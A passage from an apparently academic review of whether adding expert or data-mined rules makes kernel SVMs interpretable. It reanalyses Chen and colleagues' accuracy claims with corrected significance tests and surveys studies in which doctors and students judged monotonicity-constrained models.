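The argument for mined rules is stronger under the part of the definition that counts constraints that make the *data* easier to understand. If Chen and colleagues had printed the Breast cancer rules with feature names, any reader could have noticed the ID number and removed it. Rudin considers this kind of discovery a major benefit of interpretability. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, the performance of different algorithms on a fixed data set differed by at most 1%, but interpreting the results and reprocessing the data improved performance significantly. The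 mined rules could have helped in this way before anyone trained an SVM with them.

Monotonicity is the clearest example of a constraint that helps people understand a model. In *MonoNet*, Nguyen and Rodríguez Martínez (2019) argue that complex models are hard to interpret because their features interact, and that monotonicity lets people reason about one feature independently of the others. That is true of the direction of a feature's effect but not of its size, which can still depend on the other features. For example, if the score is x₁·x₂ and both features range from 0 to 1, raising either one never lowers the score. But raising x₁ by 0.1 adds 0.1 to the score when x₂ is 1 and nothing when x₂ is 0.

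Rudin and colleagues use "partially interpretable" too, for models whose calculations people can only partly understand or whose predictions people can understand without understanding the model. For most problems with tabular data, they prefer a model that people can understand completely, such as a small decision tree. They report that simple models usually predict about as well as complex ones on such data. All eight of Chen and colleagues' data sets are tabular, so even a successful partly interpretable SVM would have to compete with these simple models, which need no kernel.

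### Agreement with experts

An expert rule may make an SVM behave more as experts think it should. David Martens, Bart Baesens and colleagues call this justifiability, meaning that the model is in line with existing knowledge of the domain.

A model can be justifiable and still unreadable. Chen and colleagues cite research by Daniels and coworkers showing that monotone neural networks are universal approximators, meaning they can imitate monotone functions of any complexity. A network could obey a bank's requirement that a higher income never counts against an applicant and still combine income with dozens of other inputs in a way nobody can follow.

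Conversely, a model can be readable but contradict what experts know. Murdoch and colleagues describe a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia, trained on the records of 14,199 patients. Researchers could inspect it as a set of curves and two-feature maps, and they found that it treated asthma as lowering the risk of death, although doctors know that asthma raises it. The patients with asthma in the data had survived more often because hospitals treated them aggressively, so using the model to decide whom to admit could have killed people. The researchers discovered the problem because the model was readable. A constraint on asthma would have corrected that effect, but it would not have given them a reason to look for similar errors elsewhere.

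Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, keep the two properties apart in their definitions. They call a model credible if it is interpretable, gives reasons that agree at least partly with established knowledge, and predicts as well as other models. Their method adds a penalty to a linear model. Suppose a known risk factor has weight a, and another feature that always has the same value has weight d. The predictions depend only on a + d. The usual penalty for making weights sparse, |a| + |d|, is the same however one divides a total weight of 1 between the two features. Wang and colleagues' penalty is

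|d| + √(a² + d²)

which equals 1 if the known risk factor has all the weight and 2 if the other feature has it. Training therefore picks the feature that doctors recognise. The predictions are the same either way, and so is the number of weights to read. The model has become more justifiable without becoming simpler or more accurate.

There is still a case for counting justifiability as part of interpretability. Freitas, in a 2014 position paper, discusses monotonicity constraints as a way to make classifiers easier to comprehend and more acceptable to users. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms what they already know to a smaller, more opaque one. The strongest reason is that knowledge helps people predict what a classifier will do. For example, a doctor who knows that an SVM agrees with medical knowledge can use that knowledge to guess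 its output.

However, forward simulation would already measure that benefit. Counting justifiability separately would let researchers call a model more interpretable even when no reader could predict or explain it any better. It could also mislead doctors who recognise one familiar rule into assuming that the SVM is consistent with the rest of their knowledge.

### Doing without the word

Some philosophers doubt that "interpretability" is a useful concept. Maya Krishnan argues that the word and its relatives lack precise meanings when people apply them to algorithms, so they are hard to use in solving the problems that led people to ask for interpretability. Pedeferri (2021) summarises this argument in *Against Interpretability*.

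Grote (2023) takes a more moderate position in *The Allure of Simplicity*. He thinks opacity is a problem only where it prevents people from achieving some purpose, since doctors already use drugs and scanners they cannot fully explain. The two main purposes he names in medicine are making sure that a model works outside its training conditions and helping doctors and models make good decisions together. An opaque model trained on enough varied data may work in a new hospital where a transparent one fails.

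For the blast furnace, one could ask several narrower questions instead of whether the SVM is interpretable. Does it work at another furnace? Do foremen know when to overrule it? Does it always satisfy a particular safety rule? Each question has its own test, and an SVM could pass one and fail the others. Reporting the answers separately would be clearer than calling the SVM partly interpretable.

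But nobody can list every question in advance. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that people need interpretability precisely when they cannot fully specify what they want from a system, for instance because they cannot foresee every way it might fail. Grote describes how researchers examined models that detected Covid-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy, and found that many relied on text markers, the edges of the image or the position of the patient's shoulders. Few people would have thought beforehand to test whether shoulder position affected the result. Grote defends models that are interpretable by design, and he counts models with built-in domain knowledge among them.

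This reply supports readable models more than it supports adding rules. An expert rule encodes what somebody already expects. Guaranteeing it removes one known worry, which may be what a bank or hospital needs, but it does not help people find failures they have not thought of.

The table applies each criterion to an SVM with added rules. "Guaranteed" means that a rule or monotonicity constraint holds throughout a stated region. pTsm-SVM does not provide this guarantee.

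| Criterion | What one would have to observe | Does the SVM with rules meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Simulatability | People can work out the output for any input in a reasonable time | No |
| Decomposability | People can explain each input and coefficient, and how the score changes with one feature | No; guaranteed monotonicity would show only the direction of change |
| Algorithmic transparency | A proof that training reaches a unique solution | By construction if the objective stays convex, but so does the baseline |
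| Predictive accuracy | Fewer errors on new data, including within each class | Might |
| Descriptive accuracy | The SVM follows the rules on new inputs more often than the baseline does | Might; guaranteed rules hold by construction in their region |
| Relevancy | A particular audience learns something about its problem from the rules | Might |
| Real task | Doctors or foremen work better with it than with the baseline | Might |
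| Simplified human task | People predict its outputs better than the baseline's | Might, for inputs the rules cover |
| Proxy measure | Improvement on a measure that studies with people have validated | Not shown by the presence of rules |
| Rudin's constraint | A restriction on the form of the score that helps people understand it | No for soft penalties at a few points; guaranteed constraints might |
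| Justifiability | Behaviour that agrees with what experts hold to be true | Might with expert rules, and by construction where guaranteed; mined rules give no assurance |

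## What the accuracy experiments show

Most experiments on SVMs with rules measure accuracy on new cases. Expert rules have helped most where the ordinary SVM had very little to learn from. Mined rules have brought small gains, which may be due to chance or extra tuning.

### Expert rules and small data sets

Fung and colleagues tested their promoter rules on 106 DNA sequences. They trained a linear SVM on 105 of them, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this until every sequence had been tested. The SVM made 5 errors with the rules and 9 without them. Four other methods that did not use the rules made between 8 and 19 errors. Only a neural network that also started from expert rules did better, with 4 errors.

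The SVM with the rules made 44% fewer errors than the ordinary one, a difference of four sequences. Only the sequences on which the two SVMs disagree can show which is better. In the best case for the rules, both SVMs got the same 5 sequences wrong and the ordinary one missed 4 more. If the two were equally good, all four disagreements would favour the rules about 6% of the time, since (1/2)⁴ = 0.0625. If the errors overlapped less, the evidence would be weaker. The rules probably helped, but 106 sequences are too few to be confident of it.

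The breast cancer test is better evidence for the value of expertise. An SVM trained only on the doctors' two rules, with no patient data, correctly classified 73 of the 110 patients (66.4%). An ordinary SVM, trained on about 100 patients at a time in ten-fold cross-validation, reached 66.2%. Neither was very accurate, and adding the patient data to the rules brought no noticeable improvement. The rules applied directly give the right answer for only 20% of the patients, so most of the first SVM's correct answers came from extending the rules to patients they don't cover.

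Mangasarian and Wild report larger improvements, but with rules that contained much of the answer. Their checkerboard data have only 16 training points, one at the centre of each square. Rules for two of the squares supplied the correct class at 200 more points, and the SVM's boundary became much more accurate. In another test, where the points lie on two spirals, the SVM with a rule added made no errors, though it received the classes of only some of the points. Mangasarian and Wild derived this rule from the code that had generated the spirals, and they imposed it at every point, including those whose classes they had withheld.

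Their third test was to predict whether breast cancer would return within 24 months. Adding the rules halved the error rate, from 18.06% to 9.03%, which fits 28 and 14 errors among 155 patients. But the cancer returned in about 18.1% of the patients, so the SVM without the rules was no more accurate than predicting "no return" for everyone. And because Mangasarian and Wild drew the rules from a plot of all the patients' outcomes, the rules already reflected the outcomes of the patients left out for testing. They acknowledge this and leave a test with a real expert to future work. Their experiment shows that a nonlinear SVM can make good use of accurate advice, but it didn't test how accurate a surgeon's advice would be.

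Kunapuli and colleagues warn that imperfect advice can also make a model worse. They report that their method, which corrects the advice during training, is particularly effective when there are few labelled examples.

### Eight benchmarks with mined rules

Chen and colleagues compared pTsm-SVM with an ordinary SVM on eight public data sets of 208 to 1,000 records. They made ten random splits of each data set, with 70% of the records for training and 30% for testing. They used a Gaussian kernel for both classifiers and chose the settings by five-fold cross-validation on the training records. The table gives the average test accuracies and p-values they report. The last column applies a correction explained below.

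| Data set | Without rules (%) | With rules (%) | Reported p | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian | 82.54 | 85.22 | 0.03 | 0.19 |
| Breast cancer | 96.85 | 97.34 | 0.00 | below 0.10 |
| Diabetes | 75.92 | 76.67 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| German | 74.83 | 75.83 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| Heart | 83.50 | 84.25 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| Ionosphere | 93.49 | 93.96 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Liver disorders | 70.80 | 73.10 | 0.02 | 0.16 |
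| Sonar | 83.02 | 85.72 | 0.04 | 0.21 |

Every average accuracy rises by between 0.5 and 2.7 percentage points. These gains amount to small numbers of records. The gain of 2.3 points on Liver disorders means two or three more correct classifications among about 104 men, and the gain on Breast cancer means one more among about 205 samples.

Chen and colleagues call six of the eight gains statistically significant, based on a paired t-test. The test compares the average difference in accuracy between the two classifiers over ten splits with how much that difference varies from split to split. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gain at least this large if the rules made no difference, but Chen and colleagues describe it as the probability that the ordinary SVM is at least as accurate as theirs. The test calculates the p-value correctly only if the ten differences are independent.

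### Why the t-test exaggerates

The ten differences are not independent, because the splits reuse the same records. Any two training sets share about 70% of their records, and any two test sets about 30%. Each man appears in about three of the ten test sets, so if his blood tests happen to suit pTsm-SVM, he counts in its favour about three times. The ordinary significance test treats these as separate pieces of evidence.

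Nadeau and Bengio, in *Inference for the Generalization Error*, derived a correction. Suppose the difference in accuracy on a single split has variance σ², and the differences on any two splits have a correlation of ρ. The average over J splits then has the variance

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/J]

More splits reduce the second term but not the first, since they add no new records. One cannot observe σ² directly. The sample variance s² of the J differences is on average only σ²(1 − ρ), because correlated values lie closer together. Replacing σ² by s²/(1 − ρ) gives

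s²[1/J + ρ/(1 − ρ)]

The ordinary test uses s²/J and so leaves out the second term. Since ρ is hard to estimate, Nadeau and Bengio approximate it by the share of the data in each test set. With n₁ training records and n₂ test records, the variance becomes

s²(1/J + n₂/n₁)

For ten splits into 70% training and 30% test data, the term in brackets is 0.1 + 30/70 = 0.529, compared with 0.1 in the ordinary test. The t-value, which is the average difference divided by its standard error, is therefore multiplied by √(0.1/0.529), or about 0.43.

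For Liver disorders, a one-sided p-value of 0.02 with ten splits (nine degrees of freedom) corresponds to a t of about 2.4. The correction reduces t to 1.04 and raises p to about 0.16. The 95% confidence interval for the gain then runs from roughly −2.7 to +7.3 points, so the data are compatible with both a useful improvement and a loss. Of the six gains that Chen and colleagues call significant, only the one on Breast cancer might still pass the usual threshold of 0.05 after the correction. To pass, its uncorrected p would have to be about 0.001 or less, but the reported value of 0.00 could be any number below 0.005.

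The corrected figures assume that the reported p-values are one-sided. Chen and colleagues do not say so outright, but the assumption can be checked against their blast furnace results, discussed below. They list the accuracy on each of ten splits, and for the smaller of two furnaces these give a t of 2.15. The one-sided p-value is 0.03, as they report, while the two-sided one would be 0.06.

To get their value of ρ, Nadeau and Bengio also assume that a classifier's error on a test record depends on that record and on the size of the training set, but not on which records the training set contains. This is not quite true, so the corrected variance may be somewhat too high or too low. They checked the method by comparing a decision tree with a nearest-neighbour classifier on 500 samples of 300 records each from a letter-recognition data set. The ordinary test found nonexistent differences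 far more often than the intended 10% of the time, while the corrected test was usually about right or slightly too cautious. The training sets in these simulations were five or nine times as large as the test sets, compared with 2.3 times in the experiments on pTsm-SVM, so the corrected p-values here are only approximate.

A better argument for a real gain, which Chen and colleagues do not make, is that accuracy went up on all eight separate data sets. If the two classifiers were equally accurate, this would happen only once in 256 times. pTsm-SVM may well predict slightly better than the ordinary SVM in the comparison, even though the results on most of the individual data sets are inconclusive. But the two classifiers differ in more than the rules, so the rules may not be the cause.

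### The extra settings

The ordinary SVM has two settings, ν and σ, and Chen and colleagues tried ten values of each, or 100 combinations. pTsm-SVM adds two more settings, the strengths of the positive and negative rules. If they tried five values for each strength, for example, the search would cover 2,500 combinations. They used cross-validation to choose the most accurate combination, so pTsm-SVM has more ways to adapt to the data.

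Testing on separate records prevents a longer search from looking better merely because it fits the training records more closely. But the extra settings can still make the classifier more accurate for reasons unrelated to what the rules say. They change how much influence certain examples have, and some of these changes may help whichever examples one picks. One could test this by choosing 13 positive men at random from the liver data, penalizing errors on them as if a rule covered them, and tuning the strength of the penalty in the same way. If accuracy again rose by 2.3 points, the content of the mined rule would not explain the gain.

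On the Australian dataset, the baseline, an ordinary SVM, looks weak. Its accuracy has a standard deviation of 6.4 points across the ten splits, compared with 2.7 for pTsm-SVM. Chance differences between test sets of about 207 records would account for only about 2.6 points, so the ordinary SVM probably did very badly on one or two splits. Chen and colleagues also report that an earlier SVM, which combines several kernels and uses no rules, reached 86.23%, higher than pTsm-SVM's 85.22%, although the test records were different. Better tuning of the ordinary SVM might have removed much of pTsm-SVM's gain.

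Chen and colleagues list only one pair of rules for each data set, which may be another problem. If they mined these rules from one training set and used them in all ten experiments, about 70% of the test records in the other nine had helped to select the rules. This would favour pTsm-SVM, though probably only slightly, since a rule influences only which training examples receive extra weight.

The longer search also raised the average processing time on Heart from 3.9 to 15.1 seconds, for an accuracy gain of three quarters of a point. Chen and colleagues attribute the slow training to the additional settings and hope to calculate good values for them instead of searching.

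### Two blast furnaces

Chen and colleagues also used mined rules to predict whether the silicon content of the iron from two Chinese blast furnaces would be low, proper or high. They had about 800 readings from each furnace, and in each of ten experiments they trained on 700 and tested on 100. The gains in accuracy are the largest in the paper:

| Accuracy (%) | Larger furnace, without rules | Larger furnace, with rules | Smaller furnace, without rules | Smaller furnace, with rules |
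|---|---|---|---|---|
| All readings | 68.5 | 73.4 | 65.4 | 70.2 |
| Low silicon | 6.0 | 6.0 | 37.3 | 22.5 |
| Proper silicon | 82.0 | 92.2 | 79.7 | 92.1 |
| High silicon | 55.0 | 37.6 | 3.75 | 3.75 |

After Nadeau and Bengio's correction, the one-sided p-value is about 0.04 for the larger furnace and 0.10 for the smaller one, so the gain on the larger furnace may be real. However, about 75% of all readings from the larger furnace and 70% from the smaller one are "proper". Always predicting "proper" would be about as accurate as pTsm-SVM and more accurate than the ordinary SVM.

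The rules seem to have pushed the SVM toward that strategy. It correctly classified more of the proper readings but fewer of the abnormal ones, which foremen most need to know about. With the three classes weighted equally, average accuracy fell from 47.7% to 45.3% at the larger furnace and from 40.3% to 39.5% at the smaller one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the losses on rare readings. They also report Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement. It barely rose, from 0.300 to 0.312 and from 0.151 to 0.164.

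Chen and colleagues designed their later SVM with expert rules to catch the dangerous readings, and it did this better than the baseline, an SVM that already penalized some errors more than others. They ran 100 random experiments for each furnace, with 500 training and 100 test readings. Overall accuracy barely changed, from 79.13% to 79.72% at the larger furnace and from 79.81% to 79.77% at the smaller one. But at the larger furnace, the SVM with expert rules correctly classified 68.8% of the low readings that followed another low reading, up from 64.1%, and 78.6% of the high readings that followed another high one, up from 71.4%. At the smaller furnace, the figure for low readings rose by only 0.4 points. The figure for high readings rose from 46.0% to 51.5%, but the data contained only 20 high readings, of which perhaps five followed another high one, so the 100 experiments repeatedly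 tested the same few readings.

The study's main measure, a weighted accuracy that gives these repeated abnormal readings 60% of the weight, rose from 69.4% to 72.7% and from 57.2% to 59.2%. Some rise was to be expected, since the rule also gives these readings the most weight in training. Both SVMs had the same number of settings to tune, which makes the comparison fairer than the one for mined rules. However, the new SVM could penalize an error up to ten times as heavily as an ordinary one, and the baseline only up to five times. Chen and colleagues report p-values below 0.05 for the weighted accuracy. The correction for 100 overlapping splits would shrink t to about a quarter of its value, so an uncorrected one-sided t would have to be about 6.5 instead of 1.7 to reach that threshold.

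### Accuracy and the claim of interpretability

Some of these gains come with rules that mean nothing to a reader. The benchmark gain with the smallest p-value is on Breast cancer, where both mined rules use the sample's ID number. The gain on Liver disorders is in predicting a label that does not record liver disease.

In Fung and colleagues' test on breast cancer prognosis, the SVM trained on the doctors' rules used at most two of the 32 features in the patient data. A doctor can take in two weights at a glance, but the two models' accuracies, 66.4% and 66.2%, don't show that one might be easier to read than the other.

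Chen and colleagues would partly agree that accuracy is beside the point. They write that they never expected pTsm-SVM to beat the best black-box models, and they concede that even a simple neural network might be more accurate on some benchmarks. They consider its largest advantage to be transparency, which they say its competitors lack. They think the fair comparison is with the same SVM without rules.

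This is a reasonable order of priorities, but it means the experiments have no bearing on the main claim. Chen and colleagues infer interpretability from the presence of the rules, so no accuracy result could have counted against that claim.

The journal version, *Incorporation of Data-Mined Knowledge into Black-Box SVM for Interpretability*, goes further and claims in its abstract that experiments on eight data sets demonstrate superior interpretability as well as accuracy. The abstract mentions no test with readers and no measure of interpretability, only specificity and sensitivity. A positive rule has a specificity of 1 if it covers no negative examples, and its sensitivity is the share of positive examples it covers. The liver rule in the preprint covers 13 of about 140 positive training examples, so its sensitivity is about 9%. Both measures compare a rule with the labels in the data,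 so one can calculate them before training an SVM.

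## Studies in which people judged constrained models

Chen and colleagues did not ask anyone to read or judge their SVM. Other researchers have asked people to judge models trained with and without constraints from domain knowledge. None of these models was an SVM, and the constraints concerned the direction of a feature's effect rather than the class of a region. Doctors and students preferred the constrained models when they could see the constraint's effect in the model itself. Clinicians who saw only explanations of individual predictions had no overall preference.

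### Rule lists for dementia screening

Doctors often miss the early stages of dementia. Pazzani, Mani and Shankle (1997), in *Comprehensible Knowledge-Discovery in Databases*, looked for a screening rule that doctors would be willing to use. Their data came from an Alzheimer's disease registry and contained each patient's age, sex, years of education, and answers to two short tests of memory, orientation and language.

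Doctors usually add up the errors on such a test and compare the total with a threshold. Several learning algorithms did better than this, but the rules they found often treated wrong answers as signs of health. A program called FOCL produced this list from the records of 300 patients:

1. If the patient has more than 5 years of education, does not know the date and does not know the name of a nearby street, then normal.
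2. Otherwise, if the patient needs more than two repetitions to recite an address correctly and is over 86, then normal.
3. Otherwise, if the patient has more than 9 years of education and makes fewer than two mistakes recalling the address, then normal.
4. Otherwise, impaired.

For example, a 75-year-old woman with 12 years of education might know neither the date nor the street and make three mistakes recalling the address. The first line classifies her as normal. If she did know the date, she would instead reach the last line, which classifies her as impaired.

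FOCL builds each line one condition at a time, picking the condition that best separates the two groups among the patients who satisfy the earlier ones. Pazzani and colleagues give two reasons why this produces strange conditions. Few patients remain by the end of a line, so a misdiagnosis or a lucky guess can make an uninformative question look useful. Several conditions may also separate the patients about equally well, and nothing in FOCL favors the one that makes sense to a doctor.

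To prevent this, Pazzani and colleagues specified which way each feature should count. More errors and greater age could count only towards impairment, and more education only towards normality. FOCL discards every condition that points the wrong way before choosing from the rest. Unlike the penalties in pTsm-SVM, this constraint allows no exceptions, and a reader can check it by looking at each condition. The list as a whole also satisfies the constraint, so a patient who makes fewer errors can never move from normal to impaired.

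In 50 trials, each with 210 training patients and 105 test patients, FOCL was right 90.7% of the time with the constraints and 90.6% without them. The unconstrained lists had an average of 4.65 conditions, of which 2.13, or nearly half, contradicted medical expectations. The constrained lists had an average of 4.30 conditions, none of which contradicted those expectations.

Any restriction on what a program may learn can reduce overfitting, even if the restriction is false. Pazzani and colleagues therefore also reversed every constraint, so that greater age, for example, could count only against dementia. Accuracy fell significantly, to 88.1%. The reversed constraints covered the same features as the correct ones, so the difference in accuracy came from the direction of the constraints.

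The drop of 2.6 points is surprisingly small. It amounts to fewer than three additional errors among 105 patients, and the lists with reversed constraints were still more accurate than C4.5, a standard decision-tree program, which reached 86.7%. A list in which errors can count only as signs of health should have almost no way to recognise dementia. Much of its accuracy probably came from putting most patients in the larger group, whose size Pazzani and colleagues do not report. If so, even 90.7% may be only a few points better than always guessing that group. Accuracy is in any case a poor guide to whether these lists agree with medical knowledge, since reversing all of that knowledge lowered it so little.

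### How neurologists rated the lists

Pazzani and colleagues then drew 16 random samples of 200 patients. On each sample, they trained one list with constraints and one without. Two neurologists received all 32 lists on separate sheets, in random order, and rated from 0 to 10 how willing they would be to follow each list when screening patients.

The first neurologist rated the unconstrained lists 3.25 on average and the constrained ones 5.56. The second rated them 0.25 and 2.38, respectively. The first had worked with the project for about a year and knew that it aimed to produce comprehensible rules. The second had no connection with the project and did not know its goals, which makes those ratings more convincing.

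The gains of 2.31 and 2.13 points are large, at about 1.65 and 1.27 standard deviations of the differences between paired lists, and both have p-values below 0.001. But the sample for these p-values is the lists, not the neurologists. The p-values suggest that the same two neurologists would also prefer constrained lists trained on other samples of patients, but they provide very little evidence about whether other neurologists would agree.

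Even with constraints, the second neurologist was unwilling to use most of the lists. A constrained list that Pazzani and colleagues print as an example may show why. Its third line classifies anyone with more than 17 years of education as normal, so a retired professor who got every question wrong would pass the screening. Few doctors would accept this line, even though it obeys the constraint on education.

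The neurologists' ratings correlated more strongly with the number of violations in a list than with the number of conditions. In absolute value, the correlations with violations were 0.43 for the first neurologist and 0.62 for the second, compared with 0.21 and 0.02 for conditions. However, FOCL had kept all the lists short, so the study did not test how the neurologists would react to a much longer one.

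The same three researchers later extended the work in *Acceptance of Rules Generated by Machine Learning among Medical Experts* (2001), using one data set on dementia and one on the risk of intellectual disability in children. The rules with constraints were at least as accurate as those without, and medical experts were on average more willing to use them. The study adds a second medical problem to the evidence, but its summary does not give the number of experts or the size of the difference, so it does not show how strong or widespread the preference is.

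### Constraints mined from baseball data

Experts supplied the constraints on the dementia lists, but Pazzani and Bay (1999), in *The Independent Sign Bias*, derived theirs from the training data. They used linear regression to estimate the salaries of 270 professional baseball players from the players' statistics for the previous year.

Ordinary regression gave batting average, doubles and triples negative weights. According to this equation, each triple (a hit that takes the batter to third base) lowers a player's salary by $39,000 if the other statistics stay the same. Negative weights like these often arise when features are correlated, because the regression can offset a large positive weight on one feature with a negative weight on another.

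Pazzani and Bay required each weight to have the sign it would have if its feature were the only one in the equation. A computer can work out these signs without an expert. Pazzani and Bay applied the constraint to ordinary regression and to stepwise regression, which adds features one by one as long as each improves the fit. A third constrained method, mean coefficient regression, calculates each feature's weight separately and divides it by the number of features.

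The judges were 47 students who knew at least a little about baseball and received extra credit in an artificial intelligence course. They imagined being a player's agent and rated 15 equations, three from each method, from −3 to +3 by how willing they would be to use them as a rough estimate of salary. The table also gives each method's typical error on new players, measured as the square root of the average squared error in Pazzani and Bay's cross-validation.

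| Method | Constrained signs | Average rating | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression | No | −0.82 | $935,000 |
| Ordinary regression with constraint | Yes | 0.60 | $925,000 |
| Mean coefficient regression | Yes | 0.85 | $983,000 |
| Stepwise regression | No | −1.09 | $915,000 |
| Stepwise regression with constraint | Yes | −0.11 | $913,000 |

The students preferred the constrained version of both ordinary and stepwise regression, and both differences were statistically significant. Mined constraints can therefore make a model more acceptable, at least when they agree with what people already believe. The students could see that the coefficients had the right signs because everyone who follows baseball knows that triples are good.

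The students gave the highest average rating to mean coefficient regression, whose equations were the least accurate, although its lead over ordinary regression with constraints was not significant. Its typical error was about 8% larger than that of the best method. On car fuel consumption data, which the students did not see, its squared error was almost three times that of ordinary regression. Pazzani and Bay point out that people notice a wrong sign but cannot tell by eye which of two similar equations fits the data better. A preference for a constrained model is therefore not evidence that it predicts well.

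The shortest equations did not receive the highest ratings either. On the full data, constrained stepwise regression produced an equation with only two features, runs scored and runs batted in. The students rated such equations lower than those from constrained ordinary regression, which typically used four to six features. Pazzani and Bay suggest that people may be less willing to use an equation that leaves out many relevant statistics. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim, 2018) likewise found no strong preference for simple rules, and a weak preference for longer ones in some domains.

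### Clinicians and boosted trees

The neurologists and students could read the models they judged. Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025), in *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, tested constraints on boosted trees, which are too complicated to read. Boosted trees add up the outputs of many decision trees, here between 100 and 500. The models used data on 85,432 men treated for prostate cancer in the United States to predict whether a man would survive ten years after treatment.

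Five clinicians answered a survey about how an increase in each feature would change the chance of survival, other things being equal. The researchers then discussed the features on which most of them agreed with a clinical colleague. They settled on nine features for which increases should only lower the predicted chance of survival. These include age, other illnesses, cancer stage and the level of PSA, a blood marker for prostate cancer.

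With 68,345 training patients, the constrained and unconstrained models both had an AUC of 0.77. However, the unconstrained model's average prediction did not fall steadily as PSA or tumour stage increased, even in ranges with plenty of patients. Vallon and colleagues also trained both models on 300 random samples at each of 18 sizes from 100 to 8,000 patients. The constraints improved performance for samples of 100 and 200 and made no visible difference for larger ones. Reversing the constraints made performance significantly worse at every size. This agrees with the result for the dementia lists and is based on much more data.

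For their clinician experiment, Vallon and colleagues chose models trained on 400 patients, because these performed about equally well but behaved differently. Six clinicians each assessed 36 patients, making 216 assessments in total. For each patient they saw two bar charts, one for each model, in random order. Each chart showed SHAP values for the five most important features. SHAP values divide a single prediction among the features, so each bar showed how far a feature raised or lowered that patient's predicted chance of survival. The clinicians chose the chart they thought showed the better prediction and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They had watched a training video and answered ten questions to check that they understood the charts, but did not know how the two models differed.

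Participants chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%). Their average confidence was 2.62 when they chose it and 2.65 when they chose the other model. This null result is especially informative because Vallon and colleagues picked nine pairs of models from the quarter of pairs whose SHAP values differed most. Half of the patients also came from the quarter for whom the two models differed most.

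Vallon and colleagues report the overall figure in an appendix and emphasise instead that clinicians were more likely to choose the constrained model when the distance between the two models' SHAP values for a patient was larger. Within a given pair of models, each additional unit of distance raised the odds of choosing the constrained one by about 34% (p = 0.031). They interpret this as first evidence that clinicians can tell the models apart when the difference is large enough.

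There are reasons to doubt this interpretation. If clinicians guessed when the charts were similar and recognised the constrained model when the charts differed, they should have chosen it more than half the time overall. They chose it slightly less than half the time, although the confidence interval is also consistent with a weak preference for it. The result also depends on comparing patients within the same pair of models. Without that adjustment, the average distance was 5.42 when clinicians chose the constrained model and 4.88 when they chose the other, a difference about as large as its standard error. The analysis also does not account for differences between the six clinicians, each of whom contributed 36 answers.

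The charts may partly explain why clinicians showed no preference. Monotonicity concerns how a prediction changes when a feature changes, but a SHAP chart explains a prediction for one fixed set of feature values. A chart might show that a PSA of 12 lowered a man's predicted chance of survival, but not that the prediction would improve if his PSA were 15. Vallon and colleagues acknowledge that their charts may not fully capture the difference between the models. A curve of predicted survival against PSA would have shown a violation directly. The experiment therefore leaves open whether clinicians would prefer the constrained model if they could see what the constraint does.

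### Finding a mistake in a model

Constraints can also help people correct a model. *Verifying Monotonicity of Bayesian Networks with Domain Experts* (van der Gaag, Tabachneck-Schijf and Geenen, 2008) studied a model for detecting classical swine fever, a viral disease of pigs. The model is a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes and symptoms with a probability attached to each link. Two experts had supplied its structure and its probabilities, more than 2,400 in all. They had also made general statements, for example that skin haemorrhages always make swine fever more likely.

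A computer checked the network against such statements for five symptoms, which required 80 comparisons, and found four violations. In the largest, adding diarrhoea to an unsteady gait and a general appearance of illness lowered the network's probability that a pig had the virus in its blood from 0.017 to 0.014. Van der Gaag and colleagues described the pigs in these four comparisons to two independent veterinarians without showing them the network's probabilities. Both said with conviction that diarrhoea should make swine fever more likely, so the network was wrong.

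The experts' probabilities produced a model that contradicted their own general statements. Building parts of a model from expert knowledge does not ensure that the whole model behaves as the experts expect.

However, the computer found the errors, and the veterinarians only had to say which of two pigs was more likely to be ill, which they could do without reading the network. Van der Gaag and colleagues also showed them only comparisons in which the network had violated the expected direction, so someone who always chose the pig with more symptoms would have given the same answers. The veterinarians gave a medical reason, which makes it less likely that they were simply choosing this way. They also readily thought of other infectious diseases in which an additional symptom does not always make the diagnosis more likely, so experts' general statements need checking too.

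### From readable models to a kernel SVM

Willingness to use a model matters because a screening rule cannot help detect dementia if no doctor follows it, however accurate it is. But the neurologists could work out either kind of list's result for any patient by reading a few lines. They preferred the constrained lists because these agreed with medical knowledge, so their ratings measure justifiability. Pazzani and colleagues argue that this agreement also makes a list more comprehensible. This is plausible, because a doctor might remember a sensible list more easily or notice its errors sooner. However, the researchers did not ask the neurologists to recall a list, predict its output or find an error in it.

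None of the other experiments tested this. The students did not use the equations to predict salaries, and the prostate cancer specialists did not predict the boosted trees' output for a new patient. The veterinarians came closest to correcting a model, but they judged pigs, not the model's reasoning.

The dementia lists and baseball equations were also readable before anyone constrained them, so the higher ratings are not evidence that a constraint can make an unreadable model readable. In a rule list, a constraint changes conditions that a doctor can read, but in a Gaussian-kernel SVM it changes only the coefficients. The boosted trees are more like an SVM in this respect, and the clinicians who judged them showed no overall preference, even though the constraints, unlike those in pTsm-SVM, applied to every patient.

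A doctor might well be more willing to use an SVM if she were shown the rules alongside it. But she would then be judging the rules, and would give the same rating whether or not the SVM followed them.

A doctor might not rate the mined liver rule highly. Heavy drinking tends to raise both MCV and AST, so a doctor who took "positive" to mean a liver disorder caused by alcohol would expect high values of both to count towards it. The rule instead combines a high AST with a *low* MCV. The neurologists disliked the same kind of reversal in the unconstrained lists.

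## How to separate an interpretability gain from an accuracy gain

Suppose researchers asked doctors to predict an SVM's output from patients' blood tests, and the doctors predicted the output of an SVM trained with rules more accurately than that of the baseline. This would not prove that the rules had made the SVM easier to understand. If the rules had made it more accurate, doctors who know something about the disease would agree with it more often, even if they knew nothing about the SVM.

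### Agreement without understanding

Imagine participants who guess a patient's true class correctly 70% of the time and simply give this guess as their prediction of the SVM's output. They match the SVM when both are right or both are wrong. If the SVM has accuracy a and its errors are unrelated to theirs, the chance of a match is

0.7a + 0.3(1 − a) = 0.3 + 0.4a

When the SVM's accuracy, *a*, rises from 75% to 85%, the agreement between participants' predictions and the SVM's output rises from 60% to 64%. Forward simulation improves by four points even though participants have learned nothing about the SVM.

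The problem is worse when participants are more expert. Agreement would rise from 70% to 78% for doctors who are right 90% of the time, but would stay at 50% for people who guess at random.

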